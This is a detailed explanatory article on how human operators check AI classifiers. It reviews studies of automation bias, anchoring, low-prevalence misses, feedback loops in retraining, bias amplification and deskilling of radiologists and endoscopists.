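Specialists are also prone to automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested radiologists who believed they were working with an AI system. According to Physician's Weekly (2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious the image looks. The category suggested to them was right for all ten mammograms in a training set but wrong for 12 of the 40 that followed.

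Summaries from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) and the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging give these results:

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | almost 80% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | about 81% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 45.5% |

All three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was correct, so a manager who looked only at those cases would see no benefit from experience. When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years of practice, were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still less than half the time. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that rated the image as more suspicious than it was, which in a clinic could lead to needless tests.

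The drop of 36 to 60 percentage points overstates the harm. Part of it arises because correct suggestions raised scores, and a radiologist working alone would presumably score somewhere between the results with correct and with wrong suggestions. Choosing the wrong category is also not the same as missing a cancer, since neighbouring categories can lead to similar treatment. And nearly a third of the suggestions were wrong, which no hospital would tolerate. In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists who saw the marks of real software found more cancers and cleared healthy women just as reliably, so the benefit of good suggestions can evidently outweigh the harm from occasional bad ones. The experiment shows only that even very experienced people can't be relied on to notice when the machine is wrong.

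### Finding rare errors

As a classifier improves, its errors become rarer, and people are bad at finding rare things. Part of the problem is vigilance, the ability to keep paying attention. Bainbridge's half-hour limit concerned displays that hardly change, but the 11-point fall in radiologists' specificity during the morning suggests that accuracy can also decline over a session of reading images. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, however, that people in the classic vigilance experiments watched for signals that appeared briefly and vanished, whereas a scan stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. An injury report stays on the screen too, so an inattentive coder can still find the error by looking for long enough.

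People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, 16 percent when a tenth did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. The usual explanation is that people who seldom find anything learn to give up earlier, so they inspect less of each image. Eye-tracking of radiologists fits this explanation. According to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, radiologists never looked directly at the area around the tumour in more than a third of the cancers they missed. The same paper reports that giving people feedback on their eye movements did not solve the problem.

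In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) looked for the effect in a working hospital. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the breast screening service's normal work, slowly enough that cancers remained rare. In ordinary North American screening, three or four women in every thousand have cancer. Six radiologists later read all 100 mammograms in a session where half the images showed cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the same cancers during routine work than in the session. The radiologists in the session may also have been more careful because they knew it was a test. Even so, this is strong evidence that the effect extends beyond students in a laboratory.

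Applying the laboratory's miss rates to an operator who checks 1,000 of a classifier's answers gives a rough idea of the consequences:

| Share of answers that are wrong | Errors | Missed | Caught | Answers checked per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 35 | 465 | 2 |
| 10% | 100 | 16 | 84 | 12 |
| 1% | 10 | 3 | 7 | 143 |

A better classifier still leaves fewer errors in the records, because the number of errors falls much faster than the miss rate rises. But each remaining error takes much longer to find. At two minutes per check, operators need 24 minutes to catch an error when one answer in ten is wrong, and almost five hours when one in a hundred is. The miss rates used here come from searching pictures, so the rates for checking codes could be higher or lower.

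In all the experiments on suggestions described above, the machine was wrong far more than 1% of the time. If the low-prevalence effect also applies to wrong suggestions, operators in a mature workflow may miss a larger share of the errors than the participants did.

The handover also changes which categories are rare among the cases operators see. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested three methods of deciding which cases to pass to people. In one set of chest X-rays, a rare category made up 3.21 percent of the training images. When the methods passed about a tenth of all cases to people, that tenth included between 38 and 48 percent of the cases in the rare category. A rare category may therefore make up a larger share of the cases operators see after the handover, which ought to make it easier to find.

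A skewed mix can also make people less accurate on the common category. Pesenti and colleagues had 226 people each sort 150 images of galaxies into "smooth" and "non-smooth". Those given a heavily skewed mix did worse than those given a balanced one, but their accuracy fell on the common category, whereas the low-prevalence effect should have lowered it on the rare one. The researchers think the most likely explanation is that people expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after a long run of identical answers. Students do the same in a multiple-choice test when the answer is "B" five times in a row.

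This explanation came from exploratory analysis, and the participants were not specialists. An experienced coder knows roughly how common slips are across the full range of cases, but that estimate may be wrong for the cases left after a handover. If Pesenti and colleagues are right, telling operators what mix of cases to expect would be an easy improvement.

### A study in which seeing the labels mattered little

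Not every comparison finds that seeing the machine's labels has a large effect on annotators. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (Langner, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025), two annotators checked labels that the language model DeepSeek-V3 had given to 40 short Polish texts. The 24 labels included "joyful", "ironic" and "trustworthy". The annotators agreed with each other, and with the model, on 70 to 80 percent of labels. When the researchers then hid the model's labels, agreement fell only slightly and the work took about 50 percent longer. The researchers concluded that the labels could stay visible and had the annotators check another 160 texts that way.

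With two annotators, a modest amount of anchoring would be easy to miss. The published agreement scores, which count only the labels that apply to a text, are also consistent with some anchoring. Each annotator agreed slightly more with the model (0.82 and 0.80) than with the other annotator (0.79). This might be due to anchoring, or to the model's labels having fewer random errors because they were a majority vote of three runs.

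Still, the result is largely compatible with that of Schroeder and colleagues. Their unassisted workers chose only 40 percent of GPT-4's labels, so suggestions could change many of their answers. Langner's annotators mostly agreed with the model even when they couldn't see its labels. Anchoring can change an answer only when the person would otherwise have disagreed with the machine, and those are the cases for which an organisation wants a second opinion.

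The form probably explains the difference in time. When a machine has already filled in 24 yes-or-no answers, someone who agrees with most of them has little left to do. Most of Schroeder's assisted workers had to read a list of suggestions and then fill in the form themselves. The group that found the options already highlighted was the fastest of the assisted groups, but it was also the one where all five workers agreed most often.

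### Judging first

The obvious remedy for anchoring is to have operators record their own answer before they see the machine's. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach at the language-learning company Duolingo, where annotators decide what a sentence implies about the speaker, such as whether the speaker is an adult or a vegetarian. Citing Schroeder and colleagues, the researchers had annotators judge each sentence before anyone considered the model's output. A senior expert then reviewed some of the disagreements and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it. Having annotators judge first was a precaution, and the researchers did not measure how much anchoring it prevented.

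Operators who judge first lose any time that suggestions would have saved, which in Langner's small study was about a third of the time blind work took. They may also cling to their own first answer when the machine's is better. This could lower accuracy at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, where the classifier outperformed the routine process.

The Bureau planned to test this. Kaplan proposed an experiment with 1,260 online workers, in twelve groups of 100 and a control group of 60 who would see no suggestions. The experiment would vary the timing of suggestions, the description of the program, and whether workers saw a probability beside each suggested job title, a ranking of the titles, or neither. In half of the cases the probabilities or ranks would favour a title that plainly didn't fit, which would have shown directly whether a high score can lead people to choose a wrong answer.

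Kaplan apparently wrote the plan in 2015, soon after automatic coding began. The Bureau had few coders to spare for research, and Kaplan worried that a bad first experience might put them off suggestions permanently. The plan was therefore to test online workers first and use the results to inform later tests with real coders. The Bureau does not appear to have published any results, although it has since handed most of its coding to the classifier.

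Until someone tests on trained staff whether operators should judge a case before or after seeing the classifier's suggestion, it seems sensible to choose the order based on the purpose of the work. Operators who are building a gold standard or labelling data to evaluate a model should judge first, because their labels need to be independent of any suggestion. In routine work, showing the suggestion first is easier to justify if the classifier is known to be more accurate than the operators on that type of case.

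### Confidence scores and explanations

Hiding the classifier's confidence might also reduce automation bias, since an operator who sees a score of 0.97 may move on without checking. But a well-calibrated score helps operators decide where to spend their time, and without it they can't distinguish a guess from a near certainty. Schroeder and colleagues suggest instead that showing the model's confidence, or several alternative answers, might make operators less inclined to accept a suggestion. Neither approach would help with errors that operators share, such as coding "water" instead of "floor".

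An organisation can hide the whole suggestion on cases that the classifier passes to people. Pesenti and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who saw the model's prediction on such cases anchored on it. The classifier passes on these cases because its confidence in them is low, so hiding its answer loses relatively little, but people then get no help with the hardest cases.

*Assessing the Impact of Automated Document Classification Decisions on Human Decision-Making* (Stites, Howell and Baxley, 2023) found that explanations can make checking worse, although they seem to help by giving the operator something to check. At Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, 14 trained reviewers read 24 paragraphs about a weapon system and decided whether each contained secret information. They saw a correct suggestion for half of the paragraphs, a wrong one for a quarter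 and none for the rest. Correct suggestions made them better at telling secret from harmless text than they were without help, and wrong suggestions made them worse.

The most dangerous error is to label secret text as harmless. When one program made this error and supported it with a score, a list of terms and highlighted words, the reviewers' accuracy on secret text was 25 percent lower than without any suggestion. When another program made the same error without supporting information, accuracy did not drop significantly. The extra detail seems to have made the wrong answer more convincing, although none of it was evidence that the text was harmless. This result is only suggestive, because there were just 14 reviewers and the two programs were different. It also doesn't show whether the score, the list or the highlighting caused the drop.

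In a second experiment, which had more favourable results, seven reviewers worked on whole documents of up to 113 pages, and each suggestion linked to the relevant rule and passage. Correct suggestions doubled the reviewers' accuracy on secret documents and cut the time they needed by 42 percent. Wrong suggestions had no clear effect, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large drop or a large gain. Explanations that link to the relevant passage are clearly useful on long documents, whatever their effect on errors.

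Stites and colleagues also found that reviewers who wrongly agreed with the machine that a document was not secret were more confident than those who rightly disagreed. An organisation that sends a second reviewer only the answers its operators feel unsure about would therefore tend to miss the mistakes they made because they accepted the machine's wrong answer.

Some workflows make the operator write the explanation instead. Given the result from Beck and colleagues, operators who must justify a rejection but can accept with a click will probably disagree less, because the rule makes disagreeing more work. Asking for a reason in both cases removes that imbalance but slows down every decision. A compromise would be to ask for a reason on a random selection of cases, chosen before the operator answers, so that nobody can avoid the extra work by agreeing with the machine.

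## What happens when checked labels train the next model

When an operator accepts or corrects a suggestion, the result usually goes into the archive, and the next model trains on it. A wrong suggestion can go through all of these steps uncorrected.

Suppose the classifier codes the gym accident as a fall from a height. The operator may accept this without reading the report, or read it and find the code plausible because the worker did fall. An operator who objects may choose another wrong code. In each case, the database stores the wrong code as human-checked. Unless it also stores the classifier's suggestion, nobody can later tell whether an operator worked out the code or accepted the suggestion without checking it.

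Training treats every checked label as correct, including any mistakes the operators missed. If they wrongly accepted "fall from a height" for some reports, the next model learns to give that label a higher probability for similar reports, and operators will see the same mistake suggested with more confidence. If the test cases come from the same archive, their labels contain the mistake too, so the new model's score is inflated.

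### A simple model of the loop

Let e be the classifier's error rate, h the error rate of an unaided operator, and a the share of suggestions that operators accept unchecked. If operators classify the remaining cases themselves, the share of wrong labels in the archive is

e′ = a × e + (1 − a) × h

This assumes that operators are as likely to check a right suggestion as a wrong one, and that a suggestion doesn't influence those who check it. For e′ to be the next model's error rate as well, that model must train only on the newest labels and be wrong exactly as often as they are. After n rounds the error rate is

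eₙ = h + aⁿ × (e₀ − h)

where e₀ is the rate at the start. The table shows the results when the classifier starts with an error rate of 20 percent and operators have one of 5 percent.

| Accepted unchecked | Error after 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | Answers changed in the first round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 5.5% | 5.0% | 11.5% |
| 90% | 18.5% | 13.9% | 10.2% | 2.3% |
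| 99% | 19.9% | 19.3% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

The model eventually reaches the operators' error rate as long as they check some of its suggestions, but this can take a very long time. If they accept 90 percent of suggestions unchecked, halving the gap between the two error rates takes six or seven rounds of retraining, or six or seven years for an organisation that retrains annually. If they accept 99 percent unchecked, it takes 69 rounds.

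The override log reveals few of the classifier's errors. In the 90 percent case, operators change only 2.3 percent of the answers in the first round, so a manager who treats the override rate as the error rate would think the classifier almost 98 percent accurate, when it is 80 percent accurate. Of the 2.3 percentage points, 1.9 are errors that operators fix and 0.4 are correct answers that they make wrong.

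By the same formula, a good classifier gets worse if its operators are less accurate than it is. On the Bureau of Labor Statistics' gold standard, the neural network got 21.4 percent of occupation codes wrong and the routine process got 31.7 percent wrong. If operators accepted 90 percent of the network's suggestions unchecked, the next archive would have an error rate of 22.4 percent. But assuming that a model is wrong as often as its labels is too pessimistic when operators' errors are scattered, as many of the routine process's errors probably were.

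The operators' error rate may also change as they pick up the classifier's habits. Suppose it moves a tenth of the way towards the classifier's in each round. If the operators accept 90 percent of suggestions unchecked, the classifier improves and the operators get worse until both error rates settle at 12.5 percent. If they accept only half unchecked, both settle at 7.5 percent, because the classifier improves before the operators have changed much. If the classifier starts out better than its operators, they improve by working with it.

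### Outvoted corrections

A classifier that picks the most probable label can do worse than the formula predicts. Suppose all its errors come from one kind of report, where the source of injury was the floor but the classifier always suggests "water". Operators accept 90 percent of these suggestions unchecked and change 95 percent of the rest to "floor". The archive then has "water" on 90.5 percent of these reports and "floor" on 9.5 percent.

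A new model that can't tell the corrected reports from the others will pick "water", the most common label, for all of them. Picking the most common label removes operators' scattered mistakes, but it also removes their scattered corrections. The model's error rate therefore stays at 20 percent round after round, higher than the 18.5 percent in its training labels. Even if operators check half of the suggestions, "floor" gets only 47.5 percent of the labels, so the model still picks "water". They would have to check about 53 percent to change its answer.

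The new model would also give "water" a probability of about 0.9. If that is above the organisation's confidence threshold, these reports no longer go to operators, so operators stop correcting them.

Real errors probably fall somewhere between this example and the formula, since a classifier is seldom wrong on every report of one kind. But Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which the errors in labels made with suggestions were more systematic and less random than those in labels made without them, and systematic errors are worse for retraining.

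### An experiment on people and a biased model

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) traced a bias as it passed from people to a model and then to other people. Its experiments had 1,401 participants in all, most in groups of about 50.

In the main experiment, 50 people each saw 100 arrays of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the arrays were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53 percent of the time. The researchers then trained an image classifier on these 5,000 judgements. When tested on 300 new arrays, the classifier chose "more sad" 65 percent of the time, so the bias grew from 3 percentage points to 15.

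To find out why, they trained the same model on other sets of labels:

| Training labels | Labels that were correct | Bias in the labels | Model's accuracy | Model's bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 100% | 0 points | 96% | 1 point |
| True answers with 3% switched | 97% | 3 points | 94% | 3 points |
| People's judgements | 63% | 3 points | 66% | 15 points |
| Random labels, slightly more of them "sad" | 50% | 3 points | 50% | 50 points |

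The last three sets had equally biased labels, but the noise differed. When labels are random, the faces don't help predict them, so a model does best by always answering "more sad", which matches 53 percent of the labels. People's judgements contained some information about the faces, so the model trained on them used that information where it could and presumably leaned towards "more sad" on arrays that were hard to classify.

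The model trained on people's judgements was slightly more accurate than those judgements (66 percent versus 63 percent). An organisation that compared only accuracy would have approved the model and missed the fivefold increase in bias.

Next, 50 new people did the task. They first judged 150 arrays alone and chose "more sad" 49.9 percent of the time. For another 300 arrays, they gave their own answer, saw the model's, and could then change theirs. They changed it on about a third of the arrays where the model disagreed. Their answers before seeing the model's also shifted, from 50.7 percent "more sad" in the first block of 50 arrays to 61.4 percent in the last.

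Having operators judge a case before they see the classifier's suggestion prevents that suggestion from influencing their answer, but these people had learned from the model's answers to earlier cases. An operator who works with a classifier all week may reproduce its tendencies even when its suggestion is hidden.

A chain of only people did not amplify the bias. People who had seen the first group's judgements chose "more sad" 54.8 percent of the time, about as often as that group. Those who then worked with these people's answers showed no significant change, and changed their own answer in only 11 percent of disagreements. Glickman and Sharot also misled two groups about who was answering. The share of "more sad" choices rose from 50.5 to 55.3 percent among people who saw the model's answers but believed they came from a person, and from 49.0 to 54.6 percent among those who saw a person's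 answers but believed they came from an AI. Both the model's stronger bias and the belief that it was an AI therefore contributed to the amplification.

In another experiment, an accurate AI improved people's judgement instead. The 120 participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right, again before seeing a program's answer. Their average error fell from 15.0 percentage points when they worked alone to 13.5 after 30 trials with a program that was always correct. A program that overestimated by about 25 points raised their average overestimate from 0.6 to 2.7 points. Both effects grew in longer tests. People thought the accurate program had influenced them more, although both programs had about the same influence, so asking operators whether a classifier has changed their judgement may not reveal much.

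The researchers found a similar shift with Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When they prompted it for pictures of a financial manager, 85 percent showed white men. Participants were asked to pick the person most likely to be a financial manager from six faces. They chose the white man 32 percent of the time before seeing some of the generated pictures and 38 percent of the time afterward. The choices of a control group that saw abstract patterns instead did not change significantly.

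These experiments are good evidence that people can absorb a model's bias, but nobody trained a second model on the changed judgements. The task was also unusually likely to produce the effect, because people saw the faces for half a second and had no written rules to consult. An injury coder can reread the report and check the codebook. We also don't know how long the effect lasts after people stop working with the model.

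### Losing what only people know

Operators can improve the next model only if they have knowledge that the current one lacks. In *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021) call this "unique human knowledge". They found that people who received AI advice became more accurate individually, but their answers became more alike and they lost some of this knowledge.

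A group's majority vote can become less accurate even as each member becomes more accurate. For example, five operators might code accidents as slips or trips, each right 70 percent of the time, with independent errors. Their majority vote would be right 84 percent of the time. If all five then saw the same suggestions, each might be right 80 percent of the time but wrong on the same cases. The vote would then also be right 80 percent of the time, down from 84.

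A second opinion also becomes less useful when both operators make the same errors. If the first operator gets 20 of 100 cases wrong, a colleague who is right 80 percent of the time and errs independently will give the correct answer on about 16 of those 20. A colleague who makes the same errors will catch none of them, and the two will agree on all 100 cases.

Data from the 2021 experiment show how large the effect can be. The experiment used the same photo-sorting task as the delegation experiment, but 146 online workers worked alone and 160 saw the machine's suggestions. In *Roles of AI in Collaboration with Humans*, Fügener, Walzner and Gupta fitted straight lines to the data to predict the accuracy of groups of different sizes from the machine's own estimate of its chance of being right. The table gives the predictions for a typical photograph, where the estimate is 77 percent, and a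 hard one, where it is 40 percent.

| People in the group | Typical photograph, unaided | Typical photograph, with suggestions | Hard photograph, unaided | Hard photograph, with suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 81% | 56% | 54% |
| 3 | 76% | 84% | 65% | 55% |
| 5 | 82% | 84% | 74% | 54% |
| 10 | 87% | 84% | 81% | 53% |

On hard photographs, suggestions lowered one person's performance by about 2 points but lowered a group of ten's by 28. When everyone saw suggestions, the group did no better than one person because its members mostly made the same mistakes. Classifiers pass their hard cases to operators, so this is a strong reason to hide a classifier's suggestions when several people will judge the same case.

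Showing the machine's certainty may preserve some of the variety. Another 152 workers saw it along with the suggestions. Individually they were about as accurate as those who saw only suggestions, but by the same method a group of ten would get about 62 percent of the hard photographs right instead of 53. That is still well below the 81 percent for people working unaided.

Specialists can also neglect what they know. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, describes research by Michael Freeman and Liang Xinyu on radiologists who read chest X-rays. With AI predictions available, the radiologists remained active but engaged less with the patient's clinical history, and their assessments stayed closer to the AI's. If the model has no access to that history, radiologists who make less use of it neglect information that could have corrected the model.

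Fügener and colleagues suggest personalising the advice, which worked well in their simulations for both individuals and groups. Alok Gupta, one of the researchers, explains in Discovery at Carlson's *Smarts, Artificial and Human* that such a system would learn from a person's past decisions how much advice to give. That seems promising, but the system needs reliable evidence of when each person is right. If its only evidence is labels that operators made while seeing the machine's suggestions, it will underestimate anyone who correctly disagrees with the machine.

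### Keeping the origin of a label

The first step in breaking the loop is to keep better records. *Human-AI coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about recommendation systems on online platforms, where users' choices train the system that shapes their next choices. Pedreschi and colleagues point out that researchers' data typically contain the choices but not the recommendations that came before them. They want data that show, for every round, what the system recommended, how people reacted and how the retraining used those reactions.

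For a classifier, this means storing the suggestion, the version of the model that made it, whether the operator saw it before answering, and both the operator's first and final answers. A single field marked "human-checked" is not enough. With the fuller record, the organisation can treat labels differently according to their origin:

| Origin of the label | Sensible use in training |
|---|---|
| The operator never saw a suggestion | Use it |
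| The operator answered, then saw the suggestion | Use the first answer |
| The operator changed a suggestion | Use it cautiously, alongside blind labels |
| The operator accepted a suggestion | Leave it out, or give it little weight |
| The classifier assigned it alone | Leave it out |

Training on corrections calls for caution. In the example with 2.3 percent overrides, about one correction in six is a mistake, even though operators are right 95 percent of the time. On reports that the classifier always gets right, every correction is a mistake, so a model trained only on corrections would learn to get those reports wrong.

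Blind labels, which operators assign without seeing a suggestion, can repair the model much faster. Suppose the organisation hides the suggestion on a random 1,000 of its 10,000 cases a year. If operators still get 5 percent wrong, the new model can train on 1,000 labels that are 95 percent correct instead of 10,000 that are 81.5 percent correct. In the earlier example, 95 percent of the blind labels on wet-floor accidents would be "floor", so the model would stop suggesting "water" after one round.

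The disadvantage is losing nine-tenths of the labels. A code that occurs once in 2,000 cases would appear in the blind sample about once every two years, far too rarely for a model to learn it. An organisation could fill such gaps with cases whose suggested codes were accepted and which a specialist has classified again without seeing the suggestions. Labels from before the classifier was in use are also blind, though they become less useful when the codebook changes. The National Library of Medicine's current model had no such earlier labels, because its training citations all date from after machine recommendations began.

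The blind cases need to be a random sample, because a feedback loop can distort an archive even if every label in it is correct. Pedreschi and colleagues describe a simulation of predictive policing in which a program sends officers to the districts with the highest predicted crime. The officers discover and report crimes there, which leads the program to send them back. Each report can be true, but the data increasingly reflect where officers have been. A content moderation team that labels only the posts its classifier flags has the same problem, since its new training data will contain few violations of the kinds the classifier misses.

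Some workflows produce blind labels as part of routine work. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studied one in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. Otherwise, a second person decides, also without seeing the AI's answer. The paper simulated this workflow with more than 41,000 human decisions from ten data sets, including skin cancer diagnosis and fake video detection. On all ten data sets, the workflow was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by 4.45 percentage points on average.

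However, the final answers would be poor labels for retraining. When the first person was right and the AI was wrong, the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47 percent of the time, because people and the AI tend to make similar errors. People who gave a correct answer and then received wrong advice from the AI kept their answer 80 percent of the time. The workflow did better overall because the AI was right on 77 percent of cases and the second person usually confirmed its correct answers. It therefore makes sense to use the final answers for decisions and each person's own label for training. The method also needs one person on every case and a second on 22 to 49 percent of them, so an organisation that wants to save labour might use it only on a sample.

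The organisation also needs a held-out set of cases that operators classify without suggestions and nobody uses to train a model. If a new model does better on human-checked cases but not on held-out ones, it has probably learned to agree with earlier models' suggestions. The set needs new random cases every round, or it will gradually stop resembling current work.

Hiding the suggestions may not be enough, given how people's judgements shifted in Glickman and Sharot's experiment. At least some of the people labelling the held-out cases should not use the classifier in their normal jobs. If their answers begin to differ from those of colleagues who use it every day, a specialist can settle the differences without knowing who gave which answer. That would show whether the users have learned something useful from the classifier or picked up a mistake.

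## What happens to the operators' skill

Operators who have worked with a classifier for a year may judge cases differently without it. Experienced operators can lose their skill, and beginners can fail to develop it. Both can also mistake the classifier's errors for correct answers and learn them, as Glickman and Sharot's participants did when a biased model led them to judge more and more faces as sad.

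*Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, a survey about lung procedures, limits the term "deskilling" to the loss of competencies that a clinician already had, though people often use it for all of these changes. The narrower use is better because each change needs a different test.

| Change | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| An experienced operator loses an ability | Lower unaided accuracy than the same person had before, on similar cases |
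| A beginner never acquires it | Lower unaided accuracy than beginners who trained without the classifier |
| An operator learns the classifier's errors | More unaided mistakes on the cases the classifier gets wrong |

An operator can adopt the classifier's errors and still become more accurate overall. Suppose a classifier gets 10 of 100 reports wrong. At first, an operator working alone gets 80 of the 100 right, including 8 of the 10 that the classifier gets wrong. A year later, the operator gets 84 right, but only 3 of those 10. An accuracy test would show an improvement, although the operator has become much worse at catching the classifier's mistakes.

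Measuring operators' skill requires testing them without the AI, because poor results with it don't mean they have lost the skill. In an eye-tracking experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion*, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71 percent when they read alone and 39 percent when they read with it. Tests also need to use similar cases each time, since operators' scores fall when a handover leaves them only the hard ones.

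### Practice, feedback and easy cases

After a handover, operators lose the most practice in the categories the classifier handles most confidently, where they also see the fewest of its errors. Suppose an operator codes 100 falls on ice and 20 chemical burns a month. If the classifier takes over 95 of the falls and 5 of the burns, the operator is left with 5 falls and 15 burns. An experienced coder is unlikely to forget what a fall on ice is, but could more easily forget the exceptions in the codebook, if Bainbridge was right that people retrieve knowledge efficiently only when they use it often.

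Suggestions also deprive operators of feedback on their own judgement. If an operator would have coded the source of the gym accident as water but accepts the classifier's suggestion of the floor, the record is correct, but the operator never finds out that their own answer would have been wrong. If the classifier suggests water and nobody objects, the operator may take that as confirmation. In the earlier example of slips and trips, an operator working alone would disagree with the classifier on 26 of 100 cases. The operator can learn from each disagreement, but only if they commit to an answer before seeing the suggestion and somebody then establishes the correct one.

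Beginners have a further problem once the classifier takes the easy cases, because they need clear examples to learn what a category means before borderline cases make sense. Corrections from experienced colleagues are also less reliable on hard cases. In the earlier handover example, a trainee who learned from the operators' answers would get a wrong correction about 9 percent of the time on the easier cases and 30 percent on the hard ones.

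### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software marks suspected growths on the live video. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma or cancer. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. Colonoscopy involves more searching than coding an injury report, but both depend on recognising a category.

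*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 27.6 years of experience on average. The centres introduced AI software in November and December 2021. From then on, it came on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in about the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the introduction, when doctors were getting used to the software.

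| Examinations without AI | Before (795) | After (648) |
|---|---|---|
| Found at least one adenoma or cancer | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas per examination | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas per examination | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Found cancer | 0.8% | 1.2% |

The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The number of adenomas found per examination also fell, but the drop was not statistically significant. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not fall, but so few were found that the study could have missed a large change.

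An observational study like this cannot rule out that something else changed at the same time. The later patients included more men, who have more adenomas, but they were also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer. Adjusting for sex and age hardly altered the result. The reasons for the examinations were harder to adjust for because they were unknown for 37 percent of patients. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences between the patients probably remain and finds it unclear whether the later patients were randomly assigned to examinations with or without AI.

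The study also did not record withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera back, so nobody can tell whether the endoscopists had become worse at seeing adenomas or had looked for less time. Venet Osmani, quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suspects that they were busier, because the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Total workload may have risen much less, because the count covers only diagnostic examinations, and Budzyń and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to the suspension of Poland's screening programme in January 2022, which freed capacity. But the centres used that capacity to take more patients from the waiting list, who may have differed from the earlier patients.

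The results with the software on also fit poorly with the deskilling explanation. A review that Zhou cites, covering 44 randomised trials, found average detection rates of 44.7 percent with such software and 36.7 percent without it. In the Polish centres, the rate with the software was 25.3 percent, lower than the same doctors' 28.4 percent before they had it, though this difference could be due to chance. If doctors had merely come to depend on the software, they should do at least as well with it as they did before it was introduced. A change in patients or working conditions would lower the rates both with and without the software.

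Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some trials found a benefit from AI partly because the doctors had become worse at working without it. Zhou replies that one would have to check in each trial whether the doctors who worked without AI had used it elsewhere.

The fall was also very uneven. The published counts give these detection rates for examinations without AI:

| Centre | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
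| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% |
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% |

Rates fell most at the two centres where they had been highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean. An unusually good three months is likely to include some luck, so the next three tend to be more ordinary. That could explain why rates fell most at the best centres, but not why they fell at all four. The rate for the five women among the 19 endoscopists fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, and the rate for the men fell from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, so the five women account for about two-thirds of the overall fall.

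If the fall was real and AI caused it, lack of practice would still be a poor explanation, because the endoscopists did almost half of their later examinations without the software. A change in how they searched the image seems more likely. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less while using this type of software, perhaps because they were waiting for it to mark something. That habit could carry over to examinations without it.

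In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose a more benign explanation, "skill reallocation". Doctors who can rely on the software to spot growths may pay less attention to spotting them and more to exposing the whole bowel lining and deciding which growths matter. The steady rate of advanced adenomas is compatible with this explanation, but the study didn't measure where the doctors' attention went. Even if the explanation is right, the shift in attention is a problem when the software is unavailable. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call their study "hypothesis-generating" and ask for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

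### Later colonoscopy studies

A Japanese study used a similar arrangement for much longer and found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) followed one centre from 2021 to 2023, with the software in half of its examination rooms. It compared 2,356 examinations with AI and 2,356 without it, matched on patient characteristics. There were 53 endoscopists, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). In examinations without AI, doctors who had previously found adenomas in at least a quarter of patients continued to improve, while the others stayed about the same.

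This is reassuring, but the doctors could have improved for other reasons over the three years, which might hide a loss of skill. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the study, points out that the research team included developers of the software and that the study covered no beginners.

*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, notes that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the examinations without AI, and also found more adenomas of at least 6 millimetres. The letter suggests that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. Matching may have missed a difference between the two groups of patients, but if the letter is right, the adenoma detection rate could stay stable while doctors find fewer of the growths that matter most.

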